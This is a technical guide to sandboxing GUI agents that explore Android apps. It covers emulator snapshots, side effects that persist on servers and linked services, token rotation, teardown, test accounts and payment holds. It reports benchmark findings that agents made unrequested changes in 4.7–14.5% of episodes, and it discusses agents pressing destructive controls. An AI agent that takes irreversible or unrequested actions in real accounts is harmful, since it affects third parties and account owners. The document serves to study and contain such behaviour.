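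The main cause was state left over from earlier tasks. Some Android screens list apps by most recent use, so the right place to tap can depend on which apps had been opened before the recording began. Lim and colleagues rebuilt the 15 situations by hand and saved them as snapshots.

All 80 recordings came from apps that need no login and can keep their data on the phone. Repeating actions would probably fail more often in a shopping app whose home page changes every morning. Repeating actions also repeats any side effects, whereas loading a snapshot doesn't perform the actions again.

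Two runs can differ even when the snapshot restores correctly. Lim and colleagues ran six models on AndroidWorld four times each, with the same emulator snapshot, app versions and random seeds. One model completed between 60 and 66 of the 116 tasks, while two others completed the same number every time. Some of the variation came from the computers running the models. The rest came from the emulated phone, where an agent might take a screenshot during an animation, or a background service might finish at a different moment. If the first screen looks wrong after a restore, it is worth waiting a few seconds and checking again before rebuilding the snapshot.

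### What a reliable restore makes possible

If an agent can reliably restore a snapshot, it can try destructive local actions to learn what they do. In a notes app that keeps everything on the phone, for example, it can press "Delete all", see whether the app asks for confirmation, and look for a trash folder. It can then restore the snapshot to bring the notes back and try again with only one note selected.

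Snapshots also let the agent try several choices from the same state. The Android Open Source Project suggests taking snapshots between actions while an app is running, for example at a game's main menu, to avoid repeating a long start-up. An agent that reaches a dialog with three unfamiliar buttons could take a snapshot, press one button, record the result, and restore the snapshot before pressing the next.

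Lim and colleagues used this kind of branching to find out which actions help an agent recover from a mistake. They selected 100 situations and tried different next actions from each one. After each action, 12 agents took over in turn and tried to finish the task. The researchers rated each action by how many of the 12 succeeded, so nobody had to judge it by its appearance.

Lim and colleagues also measured how much it helps to go back one step. When an agent made its first mistake within three steps, the agents that continued the task did 8.8 percentage points better if they resumed just before the mistake instead of just after it. When the first mistake came after seven or more steps, the gain was only 3.4 points. The researchers went back by repeating recorded actions, but a snapshot saved during the episode would serve the same purpose.

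Starting every episode from the same clean state has a drawback, because users' phones are rarely clean. The model GUI-Owl-32B completed 43 of the 80 tasks from the beginning but only 21 when it had to continue from just after a recorded mistake, usually one that another agent had made. When Li and colleagues collected training data, they deliberately varied the agent's starting page. A developer can add variety by saving several snapshots, such as one with an empty notes app, one with hundreds of notes and one with Wi-Fi switched off, and recording which one each episode used. This is better than relying on leftover state for variety, because the developer can't reproduce leftover state or explain its effects.

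In the grocery-delivery app, an agent could try every display setting this way, but not "Empty basket", because the basket is stored on the company's servers.

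## What a restore leaves behind on servers and in linked services

Restoring the phone won't refill a grocery basket that the agent has emptied, so somebody has to add the items again through the app. Other effects can't be undone, such as a friend having read a message the agent sent.

*SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 agents on emulators, with tasks in 68 English and Chinese apps. Snapshots restored the installed apps, logins and local settings, but some apps kept data outside the emulator, so a person had to clean up after each round of experiments, for example by unsubscribing from channels. The team restored the emulators once per round and used different names in related tasks so that a folder from one task wouldn't interfere with the next. This helps keep the scores fair, but the folders still accumulate until someone deletes them.

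*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents by trial and error on cloud phones. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so the system only returns to the home screen between episodes, and files or clipboard contents may carry over. The paper notes that nobody can revert a social media post from the device, and it calls a "perfectly clean state" unrealistic. It also suggests that training with these leftovers may help agents cope better with real phones.

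Even so, they reset the phones fully from time to time, because accumulated changes could make some tasks trivial. For example, a task to create a folder is easy if the folder already exists. A full reset still leaves the posts online. The argument for tolerating leftovers is also based only on what is good for the agent, not on how the posts affect strangers who see them.

### Where the effects of each action end up

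The table covers the five actions from the grocery app, plus a file in a synced folder, a notification email and a message that someone has read.

| What the agent does | Where the effect is | What a restore removes | What else could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to dark mode | The phone | All of it | Switching back |
| Adds milk to the basket | The grocery company's servers | Nothing | Removing the milk in the app |
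| Turns on contact sync | The phone, the online address book and other devices that sync with it | The setting on the phone | Turning sync off, then deleting the uploaded contacts online |
| Invites a friend to share an order | The company's servers and the friend's phone | Nothing | Cancelling the invitation, if the app allows it and the friend hasn't seen it |
| Places an order | The company's servers, the shop, the card company and an email inbox | Nothing | Cancelling before the shop packs it, though the order record and receipt may remain |
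| Edits a shopping list in a synced folder | The phone, cloud storage and other synced devices | The edit on the phone, until the next sync | Going back to an earlier version, if the cloud service keeps one |
| Sets off a notification email | The recipient's inbox | Nothing | The recipient can delete it |
| Sends a message that someone reads | The recipient's phone and memory | Nothing | Nothing, though the sender can apologize |

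The dark-mode row applies to apps that keep the setting on the phone. Some apps save display settings to the user's account, so a change to dark mode survives a restore, as the basket does. A developer can check by changing the setting, restoring the phone, and seeing whether the change returns once the app contacts its servers.

An agent can turn on contact sync with one tap, and the app may then upload the whole address book within seconds. After a restore, the switch is off again and the phone looks as if sync had never run, but the names and numbers are still online. Some apps also notify people when someone they know joins, so turning on sync can alert everyone in the address book.

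File sync can undo a restore. Suppose the agent deletes a shopping list from a synced folder on the phone, and the sync service then deletes the copies in the cloud and on a laptop. The restore brings the list back to the phone. At the next sync, the service may delete it again or treat it as a new file and send it back to the laptop. The result depends on how the service determines which version is current, so the developer should test this with a file that doesn't matter.

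Several of these actions can be undone only for a while. An invitation may be easy to cancel before the friend opens it, and an order before someone packs it. An exploration can last for hours, so cleaning up at the end would often be too late. The agent should undo such an action straight away or not take it.

This also limits the branching described earlier, in which an agent saves a snapshot at a dialog and tries each button from the same point. Restoring the snapshot undoes each attempt in a notes app that keeps everything on the phone, but the grocery app's servers keep the effects of every attempt. If two of the buttons place an order with different delivery times, the agent ends up with two orders.

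### When the phone goes back and the server does not

A restore can also cause new problems, often starting with a failed sign-in, because it returns the phone to an earlier state but doesn't change the server.

Many apps sign users in with OAuth, a standard that gives the app two digital passes, called tokens. The access token lets the app make requests and expires fairly soon. The refresh token lasts longer, and the app exchanges it for a new access token. Some services also replace the refresh token at every exchange and retire the old one, which is called rotation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standard, describes rotation in its 2025 security guidance as a way to detect stolen tokens. If a retired token is used again, two parties may hold copies, and the server can't tell which is the thief, so it rejects the old token and cancels the current one.

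A restored phone can look just like that thief. Suppose a developer saves a snapshot at noon with an access token that lasts an hour:

- At 12:10 the first episode runs normally, because the access token is still valid.
- At 13:10 the second episode starts from the snapshot. The access token has expired, so the app exchanges its refresh token for a new pair, and everything still works.
- At 13:40 the third episode starts from the snapshot, which brings back the old pair. The app sends the retired refresh token, and the server refuses it and signs the account out.

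Once the login saved in a snapshot stops working, every later episode from that snapshot will begin at a sign-in screen, and an agent may record this as the app's normal first page. A developer who tests the restore only once, soon after saving the snapshot, won't see the problem. Signing in again after each restore avoids it, but takes time and may trigger risk controls. The developer can also clean up the account and save a new snapshot whenever the login stops working.

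An exploring agent can break a snapshot's saved login with one tap. Most apps have a "Log out" button, and tapping it may cancel the login tokens on the server. A phone restored from the snapshot then looks signed in until the app makes a request. "Sign out of all devices" and "Change password" can break the login in every snapshot that uses the account.

A restore can also leave the phone with older records than the server. A shared shopping list may have reached version 8 on the server while the restored phone holds version 5. When the agent adds eggs, one app will fetch version 8 first, another will ask the user to choose between the two versions, and a badly designed one may overwrite the newer list with the older. An agent that is asked to choose may conclude that adding eggs always leads to that question.

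A restore can also cause the app to send the same thing twice. If the developer saves the snapshot while an invitation is waiting to go out, the app may send that invitation again after every restore. Some services put a unique number on each request so that the server can ignore repeats. This helps only if the app assigned the number before the snapshot and the server still has a record of it. It is safer to save the snapshot after the app has finished sending and syncing.

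### Undoing an episode through the app

Since a restore can't undo changes on the server, the most direct remedy is to undo them through the app. Beechey and colleagues have the agent do this in the last of three phases. The agent first sets up what the task needs, such as a file, then carries out the task, and finally returns the phone to a neutral state, for example by deleting the file. It must complete each phase before starting the next.

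Beechey and colleagues' system moves to a new task when the agent runs out of steps, and it ends an episode early if the phone fails. In either case, the agent may never reach the teardown phase, even though a confused agent is probably the most likely to have left a mess. The developer therefore needs a separate cleanup that runs however the episode ends.

*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test with 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps on real phones, gives the most detailed account of teardown on commercial apps. The researchers wrote reverse tasks for a reliable agent to carry out. To reverse "Turn on senior mode" in the shopping app Pinduoduo, for example, the instructions give the corner of the screen to look in and the button to press. A missing button means the mode is already off, so the agent is instructed to stop in that case, which makes the reset safe to run twice.

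After each round of tests, the agent runs 255 of these resets. Some reverse a single task, while others clean up after several, such as one that deletes the search history in a news app. More than 90% of the resets succeed, which is good for live apps, but up to about 25 can still fail per round.

The researchers classed other tasks as impossible to reset. One asks the agent to mark every message as read on the video site Bilibili, and afterwards nobody can tell which messages had been unread. The researchers kept such tasks usable without a reset by accepting more than one kind of success. For instance, a daily sign-in task succeeds if the agent presses "Sign In" or if the screen shows that the account has already signed in that day.

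Wu, Yang and colleagues also list tasks that need no reset, such as opening a news article and liking it. They call this purely observational because it doesn't affect the next attempt. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the like changes a public count on somebody else's article. A developer who wants to protect other people should treat it as a side effect.

All 255 resets depend on people who already know how the apps work. An agent in an unfamiliar app may create a shared list long before it learns how to delete one. It can limit what it leaves behind by creating one item, looking for a way to delete it, and recording the create and delete controls together before it creates anything else. If it can't find a way within a set number of steps, it should stop and leave the item for a person to remove.

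Teardown should come before the restore, because the phone may hold information that the cleanup needs. Once the restore turns contact sync off, for example, the app may no longer offer to delete the contacts it uploaded. At the end of each episode, the developer or a script can:

1. Stop the agent, but leave the phone connected.
2. List the changes in the agent's log, and look for others by opening the account on a second device.
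3. Undo the changes through the app, starting with the most recent, since later changes may depend on earlier ones.
4. Check the account again on the second device.
5. Restore the snapshot and make sure the app can still load data from its servers.

If step 4 finds something that won't go away, the developer should write it down before starting another episode. Otherwise, an agent whose account still shows an old order may record "Order again" as a button that every user sees.

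Some operators supply an interface for deleting test data or returning a test account to its original contents. Using it is usually better than tapping through menus, because a script can call it even after the agent has failed. It normally changes only the operator's own records, so it won't recall an email and may not delete contacts that another company has already copied. Agent developers unconnected to the operator may also have no right to use it.

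### Restoring the servers as well

Developers can avoid most of these problems by running the servers themselves, so they can restore the phone and server together. Zhou and colleagues put each emulator in a container with its apps' servers and a program that accepts commands such as "reset".

*MobileWorld* explains how it restores the server for Mattermost, an open-source workplace chat app. MobileWorld's developers created chat histories and saved the database and stored files in one folder. Before each task, the system copies the saved folder back and then starts the server. It can also add new messages if a task needs them. The phone starts from its own snapshot, so the phone and server have the same messages.

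The drawback is that the agent learns a substitute for the real app. In MobileWorld, Mattermost replaces Slack, the social network Mastodon replaces X, and a shop called Taodian replaces Taobao. The developers also had to modify the Mastodon app, which required an encrypted connection, to work with their local server. They replaced Taodian's server with a simple stand-in that reads from files. The mail app copies Gmail's interface and saves each "sent" email to a file on the phone, where the tests can check the recipient and the text.

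Restoring a self-hosted server also resets only the apps that use it. Some MobileWorld tasks depend on the live web, such as finding today's highest temperature in Beijing. Others let the agent call outside tools, including a set for GitHub. Looking up a temperature is harmless, but if a tool changes something on an outside service, restoring the local servers won't undo it.

If no open-source app resembles the one a developer is interested in, the developer may be able to rebuild that app. Because exploring real apps can change remote state or complete transactions, *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,570 recordings of people completing tasks to build 50 imitation apps that run in a browser and that an agent can reset at will.

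A rebuilt app can misrepresent what a control does. In the Chinese services app Meituan, the first tap on "Disable quick pay" only opens a confirmation. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the app with a method modelled on PhoneWorld, another project from about the same time, the same tap turned quick pay off at once. The rebuilt app still passed a test that checked only the final setting. An agent that explored it would wrongly learn that the real app has no confirmation step, where a user might change their mind.

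Their method replays each recording in the rebuilt app and compares the intermediate steps too. On 200 recorded tasks from ten apps, 91.1% passed all six of its checks, compared with 59.8% for the best alternative they tested. But the recordings show only what people did. Controls whose behaviour can't be inferred from the recordings remain visible in the rebuilt app but do nothing. Leaving them inactive is a sensible way to avoid inventing behaviour, but an exploring agent looks for untried controls and may record that these have no effect. The developer should mark their effects as unknown in whatever the agent learns.

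### Checking for leftovers

The agent's log is a poor guide to what it left behind, because it contains only what the agent meant to do and what appeared on the screen. A developer can find more by comparing the state before and after an episode, but only in the parts of the state they can read.

On the phone, software can watch for changes that don't appear on the screen. In *OS-Sentinel*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) record the size, owner and modification time of system files after each step and turn the list into a hash, a short code that changes if the list does. Their example is an agent altering a hidden settings file. The hash alone doesn't identify the file, so a developer should keep the full list as well. Since phones write files all the time, many differences will be harmless. The method also doesn't check the server, and an agent could publish a post without changing any of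 the monitored files.

With a self-hosted app, the developer can look in the server's database. MobileWorld does this for 95 of its 201 tasks, for example to check that a reply on Mastodon has the right text. This check confirms that an expected change happened. To find unexpected changes, the developer has to compare the whole database with the saved copy.

MobileGym, by Wu and colleagues, simulates an entire phone. An agent's actions can alter only a small part of the stored data, such as the user's profile and settings, while products and public posts stay fixed. The system compares the changeable part across the whole phone at the start and end of an episode and reports any difference the task didn't call for.

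Wu and colleagues ran nine agents on 256 tasks and found unexpected side effects in 4.7% to 14.5% of episodes. More capable agents did not reliably cause fewer side effects. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro completed 52.0% of the tasks and had the lowest rate of side effects, while Qwen3.6-Plus completed 45.7% and had the highest. Among five smaller models built for operating screens, the rate ranged from 7.6% to 14.1%. When Wu and colleagues trained their own agent, they lowered its reward when it caused side effects, so the comparison used to detect side effects can also discourage them.

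These figures come from assigned tasks in simulated apps, so they don't give a rate for exploration. An explorer has no assigned outcome to compare its changes with, and it will probably change more because its job is to press controls it hasn't tried. The simulation also leaves out the companies' real servers, where many of the lasting effects would be. The figures do show that agents often make changes nobody asked for, even with a clear instruction.

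The developer can't read a commercial app's database, but can see what the server currently holds by signing in to the same account on a second phone or a browser that is never restored. Using several devices on one account can cause problems, however. Before the first episode, the developer should photograph or export the basket, order history, address book, sent messages, connected services and notification settings, then compare these records with the account after each teardown. The developer needs to reload each page on the second device before comparing, because it may also be showing an old copy.

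Some effects are visible only to other people. A review may appear on a public page but not in the account's own history, so it helps to look from a different account or while signed out. The developer can also set up inboxes to catch messages. If every contact on the device belongs to the development team, as it should, anything that arrives shows which contacts the agent's actions reached.

An inbox can also stay empty because it doesn't work, so the developer should first send an invitation by hand and check that it arrives. Using a different address for each episode, where the app allows it, makes it easier to trace a message to the episode that caused it. The unique labels that Lee and colleagues' agent put in the names of new records can serve the same purpose.

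Some messages arrive long after the episode. A shop may send a reminder the next day about items left in the basket, or ask for a review a week after delivery. The developer should keep the inboxes open for a while after exploration ends. The inboxes will catch only messages to addresses the team controls, so an agent that types a telephone number from a web page can still reach a stranger.

### What 300 clean episodes can show

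Even if the developer checks everything after each of 300 episodes and finds no leak, the true leak rate may still be above zero, because rare leaks can fail to appear by chance.

If each episode has a probability p of leaking, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 episodes is (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

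p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

Even after 300 episodes without a leak, the leak rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, roughly one developer in twenty would see 300 clean episodes and might think the setup never leaks, but another 10,000 episodes could produce about 100 leaks. Dividing 3 by the number of clean episodes gives nearly the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean episodes.

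Three hundred episodes without a leak are enough to rule out a high leak rate. At 4.7%, the lowest rate of side effects in MobileGym, the developer would expect about 14 leaks, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the checks catch every leak. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. It is also doubtful that the episodes are independent, since an agent that starts from the same snapshot each time may keep visiting the same few screens. In that case, 300 episodes provide a lot of evidence about those screens and very little about the invitation button that the agent never reached. The developer should record which controls the agent pressed and how often it pressed the risky ones. A new version of the app or the agent can change the rate, so the count should start again after an update.

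## Setting up and retiring test accounts

Checking an account after each episode shows what the agent changed, but how much the change matters depends on whose account it is. A virtual machine protects its host computer, but not the accounts people sign in to from inside it.

ChatGPT's cloud browser is a current example. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a separate computer, without the cookies, saved passwords or open tabs from the user's own device. At launch, OpenAI limited it to public pages, and a task stopped if a website required a login. In August 2026, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported that users can now sign in to their own accounts, and that the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. OpenAI's suggested tasks include comparing plans in a utility account and updating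 records in accounting software.

The user types the password into a secure form that sends it straight to the remote browser, so the model never sees it. But once the browser is signed in, the agent can change an invoice without the password. Clearing the site's data afterwards signs the browser out but doesn't restore the invoice. OpenAI also designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse. This helps when the agent recognizes such an action, but an agent pressing unfamiliar controls often can't.

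Manus, another hosted agent, works similarly. Its *Cloud Browser* invites users to log in to personal or work accounts so that the agent can check email or post on social media. For later sessions, Manus loads the saved cookies into a new browser sandbox, so the agent gets a clean browser but the same account.

These products are designed to act in people's real accounts. An exploring agent has no task that requires one, so it should use a different account or none at all.

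### Exploring without an account

Some apps show a lot to people who haven't signed in. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* compared several explorers on 20 Android apps, starting each from a fresh installation and logged out where applicable. The paper's own explorer averaged about 148 different screens per app, but the paper considers login states and personalized content largely beyond the reach of autonomous exploration.

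In the grocery app, a logged-out agent might learn how to search for milk and filter the results, but not how to repeat an order or invite a friend. It will probably also find the registration form. The developer should tell it to stop there, or it may create an account that nobody is tracking.

OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in which the agent ignores the browser's existing cookies and can't use the user's online accounts without specific approval.

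### Three kinds of test account

When the agent needs an account, the developer may be able to get one from the app's operator, use one that belongs to an organization, or register one like any other customer. For business software, the operator may supply a test tenant, which is a separate space with its own users and data.

| Kind of account | What it isolates | Whether the terms allow it | Who can still be affected |
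|---|---|---|---|
| Test user or test tenant from the operator | The agent's activity from the operator's real users | Yes, for the purposes the operator lists | People with a role in the test, and anyone reachable through connected outside services |
| An organization's dedicated account | Employees' own accounts | Often, but the app's rules on automated use still apply | Colleagues, customers and anyone else the account can reach |
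| Ordinary throwaway registration | A real user's history and contacts | Depends on the app, and many operators restrict extra accounts, false details or automation | Anyone the app lets a normal customer contact |

A platform's operator can isolate a test account better than anyone else can. Under the rules in Meta's *Test Users*, updated in April 2026, a simulated Facebook account can interact only with other test users and with real people who have a role on the developer's app. Nobody else can see the data it generates. Meta also exempts these accounts from its spam and fake-account checks.

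However, developers may use test users only to test their own app's integration with Facebook or simulate how that app performs, and each app can have at most ten. This doesn't cover an outside developer who wants an agent to learn the Facebook app itself. Meta has also temporarily stopped apps from creating new test users. In a forum post, *Inquiry Regarding Creating Test User for Review Process*, a developer who ran into this restriction considered registering a temporary account by hand but found that it would also need a developer registration.

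The isolation also covers only Facebook. Suppose the grocery company lets customers sign in with Facebook and tests the sign-in with a Meta test user. The test user can't contact ordinary Facebook users, but its grocery order goes to the grocery company's servers, and a shop may pack it.

Microsoft recommends giving an agent a dedicated machine, an account with only the permissions it needs, and a list of approved websites and apps. This advice is in its preview documentation for computer use in Copilot Studio, a tool that lets agents operate Windows computers. By default, the tool uses the credentials of the person who built the agent, so a dedicated machine needs a dedicated account too. Microsoft warns that if the builder shares an agent that uses their credentials, anyone using it can act with the builder's access on that machine.

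The tool's list of approved sites stops the agent from acting on other sites, but not from opening them. Even on approved sites, a dedicated account usually works inside the organization's real systems. An account that can see the staff directory may be able to message everyone in it. If the software's operator offers a test tenant, using that is safer.

An ordinary throwaway account is the easiest kind of test account to get, but it protects other people least. The operator treats it as a normal customer's account, so its messages reach real people and its orders reach real shops. Creating one may also violate the app's terms. Adweek's *Facebook Implements New API-Controlled Test User System for App Developers* reported that the fake accounts developers had been creating by hand violated Facebook's terms, and that the company's test users should remove the need for them. That report is old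 and covers only one operator, so developers need to read each app's current terms.

Permission to open an account doesn't necessarily include permission to automate it. OpenAI notes that websites can choose to block its cloud browser, even if they work normally in the user's own browser. If the terms forbid the account or the agent, the developer has the same options as when an app blocks emulators, except switching to a real phone.

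### How Facebook separated simulated users from real ones

Facebook has offered official test accounts since 2007. In *Test Accounts for App Developers*, Cheever (2007) announced accounts that couldn't see real users or be seen by them. The company promised not to disable these accounts for being fake, but could still disable them for other violations.

A later system called WW put many simulated users on Facebook's real infrastructure. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) explains that each simulated user was a bot with a test account. The bots sent each other messages and friend requests by directly calling the same server code that handled real users' requests, without using the app's screens. Privacy rules and a layer of software that controlled what the bots could see and do kept them apart from real users. Facebook also had to exclude them from its usage statistics and reduce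 the risk that they would crash or overload the service.

This allowed the company to study behaviour that it couldn't permit among real people. For example, it could train a bot to look for potential scam victims among other bots, and search for platform changes that would make the scam harder.

Ahlgren and colleagues also distinguish bots that can only read from bots that can write. Since a read-only bot can't change anything, it could work with real data. But opening a message in an app often marks it as read, so they count fetching a message as an action and treat only reading the fetched message as harmless. This distinction is also useful to anyone who wants an agent to just look around an account.

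Outsiders can't reproduce WW on Facebook because they don't control its servers or privacy rules. Ahlgren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may not be able to experiment with such systems directly, and suggest building similar systems from open-source parts. The self-hosted apps described earlier apply the same idea on a smaller scale.

The company, now called Meta, later used WW to give test accounts a history. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Test Universe" where simulated users post and message each other every day. By August 2023 it had 82,177 test users, and about 21,000 employees had claimed one for manual testing. Meta also gives accounts with a history to its automated testing system, Sapienz, which explores the apps through their screens much as a GUI agent does.

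WW has also influenced work outside social media. *EvoCLINICAL* (2023) continues this line of research with a software replica of an automated cancer registry system.

### Setting up the account

For an ordinary or dedicated account, the developer can work through these steps before the agent's first episode:

1. Read the terms on multiple accounts, registration details and automated use. Save a dated copy.
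2. Register with an email address and phone number that the development team controls. Write down who is responsible for the account and when it should close.
3. Remove links to real people. Check the phone number, recovery email, contacts, calendar and shared storage, as well as any other account signed in on the device.
4. Add realistic content, such as past searches, saved lists and a delivery address that belongs to the team.
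5. Set up a second test account to receive messages and invitations. Make it the first account's only contact.
6. Limit what the agent may do in each episode, for example to two invitations and no public posts. Leave out any way to pay.
7. Record what the account contains, sign in on the emulator, and save the snapshot.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong on Android. A developer may create a new grocery account but install the app with a personal Google account, which can bring real contacts and calendar entries onto the emulator. A phone number can also link the test account to real people, because many apps suggest an account to people who have its number in their address books. If the recovery address belongs to a real person, that person may receive the account's notifications, and an agent with access to the inbox may be able to reset passwords for other accounts.

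Using a second test account as the contact in step 5 lets the agent learn how invitations work from both sides. In the grocery app, one test account invites the other to share an order, and the developer can see what the invitation looks like when it arrives. The agent can still type in a stranger's address, so it should stop before sending unless the app or a filter can restrict recipients.

The content added in step 4 can greatly affect what an explorer finds. Alshahwan and colleagues ran Sapienz on five Meta apps, both with empty accounts and with accounts that had a history. With the history, it reached 61% more endpoints, which are roughly the screens and other points where the app exchanges data with the server. Over ten versions of each app, it also found 560 distinct crashes, compared with 260 using empty accounts.

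Most of the additional crashes came from the Facebook app on Android. In the other four apps, the total rose from 140 to 174, or about 24%. That is still a substantial benefit, but a little content is unlikely to double what an agent discovers.

With the empty accounts, the explorer also reached some functions that it missed with the others, including the introductory screens for new users and settings deep in the menus. It was more likely to get to those settings because it had fewer posts and messages to open. It is therefore worth exploring with an empty account first and then adding content to it.

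### The accounts in MAS-Bench

*MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) documents an example of test accounts in commercial apps. The benchmark has 139 tasks in 11 Android apps, including Amazon, Gmail and YouTube. It tests whether agents work faster when they can combine taps with shortcuts, such as a link that opens a search page directly. Agents can also explore the apps and create their own shortcuts.

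Before the experiments, the researchers registered anonymous accounts with no real user's data. They installed all 11 apps on one emulator, granted the necessary permissions, signed in, and saved the whole device as a single snapshot, which they restored after each task. Using the same accounts throughout also helped keep recommendations in apps such as YouTube fairly stable.

For email tasks, the agent writes to other test accounts that reply automatically. This is a good solution, because the agent gets a realistic answer without bothering anyone. (A developer who copies it should limit the number of replies, or two automatic accounts may keep writing to each other.)

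Zhao and colleagues say that actions such as sending an email or adding an item to a cart affect only the test accounts and never real users or production systems. It is plausible that these examples don't affect real users, but the claim about production systems goes too far, since adding an item to an Amazon cart changes a record on Amazon's servers. The effect on Amazon is tiny, but the record can remain after the emulator returns to its snapshot.

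Leftover items could also affect the results. In about 37% of the single-app tasks, a later task adds requirements to an earlier one. If the first task leaves the right product in the cart, the second may look partly complete before the agent starts. The benchmark's automatic judge receives a description of the agent's steps and the final screenshot, so it might not detect that the product was already there. Zhao and colleagues don't report how they empty the carts between tasks.

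### Why parallel emulators need separate accounts

Zhao and colleagues say that each emulator in MAS-Bench has its own snapshot rollback, which allows parallel tasks "without cross-contamination". That holds for data stored on the emulators, but tasks that use an online cart can still interfere with each other unless each emulator also has its own account, which the paper doesn't mention.

Suppose a developer restores ten emulators from one snapshot that is signed in to the grocery app. The emulators can't see each other's files, but all ten use the same account and basket. One agent adds milk. Another opens the basket for the first time and records that new customers start with a carton of milk. A third presses "Empty basket" while a fourth is at the checkout, and the fourth concludes that the checkout button is broken.

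Agents can disturb many of each other's episodes even if each one rarely changes anything important. If each of nine other agents independently has a chance q of changing something an episode depends on while that episode is running, the chance that none of them interferes is (1 − q)^9. When q is 10%, this is about 39%, so other agents would disturb roughly six episodes in ten.

Even agents that only look around can interfere with each other. If one opens a message, the others may no longer see it as unread. The shared login can also get all ten emulators signed out if the service rotates its refresh tokens, because each emulator holds a copy of the same token.

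Cloud browsers can create the same problem without an emulator. AWS's *Browser profiles* describes how developers can sign in once, save the browser's cookies and local storage as a profile, and start later sessions already signed in. This saves time, but ten sessions from one profile would still use one account. Manus checks for conflicts between the login states of several sessions, but this doesn't give each session its own shopping basket.

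To avoid these conflicts, the developer can prepare one base snapshot with the apps installed and nobody signed in, then sign in to a different account on each emulator and save a separate snapshot for each. Each account also needs its own shared lists and groups, since two accounts that edit one list can interfere just as easily. Meta has a similar rule in its Test Universe, where each claimed test user has a single owner.

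If the operator permits only one account, the agents should take turns on any function that reads or changes server-side state. They can still run in parallel on functions that use only the emulator.

### How accounts fail

Even a well-prepared account may stop working. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* lists cooldown periods among the things that can make a device unavailable, along with the lost logins and risk control mentioned earlier. The team's scheduling system tracks the availability and risk control level of each device's accounts and saves the account's state with the record of each run.

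An exploring agent needs similar records. Otherwise, it may treat a temporary restriction as part of the app's normal design. The right response depends on what has happened:

- **Expired sign-in.** The session has run out or the server has cancelled it. A person can sign in again and save a new snapshot.
- **Verification demand.** The operator asks for a captcha, a code or proof of identity. The agent should stop and leave the decision to the person responsible for the account. If the operator wants proof of an identity that doesn't exist, the account can't continue.
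- **Cooldown.** The operator temporarily refuses some or all actions. The developer should wait until it ends and find out whether the agent was doing something too often.
- **Suspension.** The operator has closed or blocked the account. The developer should stop all exploration of that service and contact the operator, and shouldn't register a replacement to carry on.

An operator may also restrict an account in less obvious ways, such as hiding its posts from other people or removing a button, while still letting it browse normally. The second test account can help reveal this, for example if an invitation seems to go out but never arrives. The developer should then mark any screens recorded since the last successful check as uncertain.

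An operator may also restrict other accounts that it links to the same person or device. This is another reason to keep a real user's account off an exploration phone, even for a quick test.

### Closing the account

Test accounts also become less useful through normal use. Alshahwan and colleagues give the example of an automated tester that has opened every new message, so there are no notifications left to read. Meta therefore deactivates each test user after Sapienz has used it a set number of times. A developer can set a similar limit, or close an account when cleaning it takes longer than preparing a new one that the terms permit.

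Uninstalling the app doesn't close the account, and neither does clearing the browser's cookies. To retire it, the developer should:

1. Stop every agent that uses the account.
2. Undo any remaining changes, cancel subscriptions, leave shared lists and disconnect linked services.
3. Save a record of the account's contents and the name that other users see.
4. Choose the operator's option to delete the account. Deactivating it may only hide it.
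5. Delete the snapshots, browser profiles and stored passwords that could sign in to it.
6. Keep the email address and phone number until the operator confirms the deletion and any waiting period has ended.
7. Look for the old profile, reviews and messages from another account.

Step 5 should follow soon after step 4, because some services cancel a deletion if anyone signs in during the waiting period. An emulator restored from an old snapshot could sign in by accident. The phone number in step 6 matters because phone companies reassign numbers, and the next owner might otherwise receive the account's security codes.

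Operators differ in what they remove when an account is deleted. According to Meta's *Test Pages*, deleting a test user also deletes all the test pages it created. On ordinary services, messages often stay in the recipients' inboxes, and the company may keep order or security records for some time. The developer should check the operator's privacy policy for how long records are kept, and note what will remain. In the grocery app, for example, the second test account may still show an invitation from the deleted one, so the developer should keep the second account open until they have checked for it.

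## Keeping real money out of exploration

A test account needs the most care when it can pay for things. Restoring the phone doesn't cancel an order, because the grocery company still has the order and the card's issuer has already set the money aside. The charge goes through without any further input from the phone.

### One grocery order, from tap to settlement

Suppose the agent taps "Place order" on a $40 basket with a saved card. The phone sends the order to the grocery company's server. The company then asks its payment processor, which handles card payments for shops, to charge the card. The processor passes the request through a card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued the card. The bank usually answers within seconds.

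Many shops collect card payments in two stages, as the payment processor Stripe explains in *Place a hold on a payment method*. First the bank authorizes the payment by reserving the amount on the card. Later the shop captures the payment by collecting the reserved money. This suits groceries, because the final bill depends on what is in stock. If the bank reserves $40 but the shop has no onions and the bill falls to $37, the shop can capture $37 and the hold on the other $3 ends. The captured money reaches the shop's account at settlement.

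| Who | What they can stop | Their last chance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, or software that checks its actions | The order | Before the tap |
| The card network | The payment request | While passing it to the bank |
| The bank that issued the card | The hold on the money | When it answers the request |
| The account holder | The order | The company's cancellation deadline, often when packing starts |
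| The grocery company, through its processor | The charge | Just before capture |

After capture, the company can only send a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction.

Cancelling in time doesn't always free the money at once. According to *Place a hold for a payment*, from Mollie, another processor, the issuing bank decides if and when to release a hold. If nobody captures the payment, the hold expires. For an online Mastercard payment, Stripe normally allows seven days, while Mollie lists 30. An agent that places and cancels ten $40 orders could therefore tie up $400 for days.

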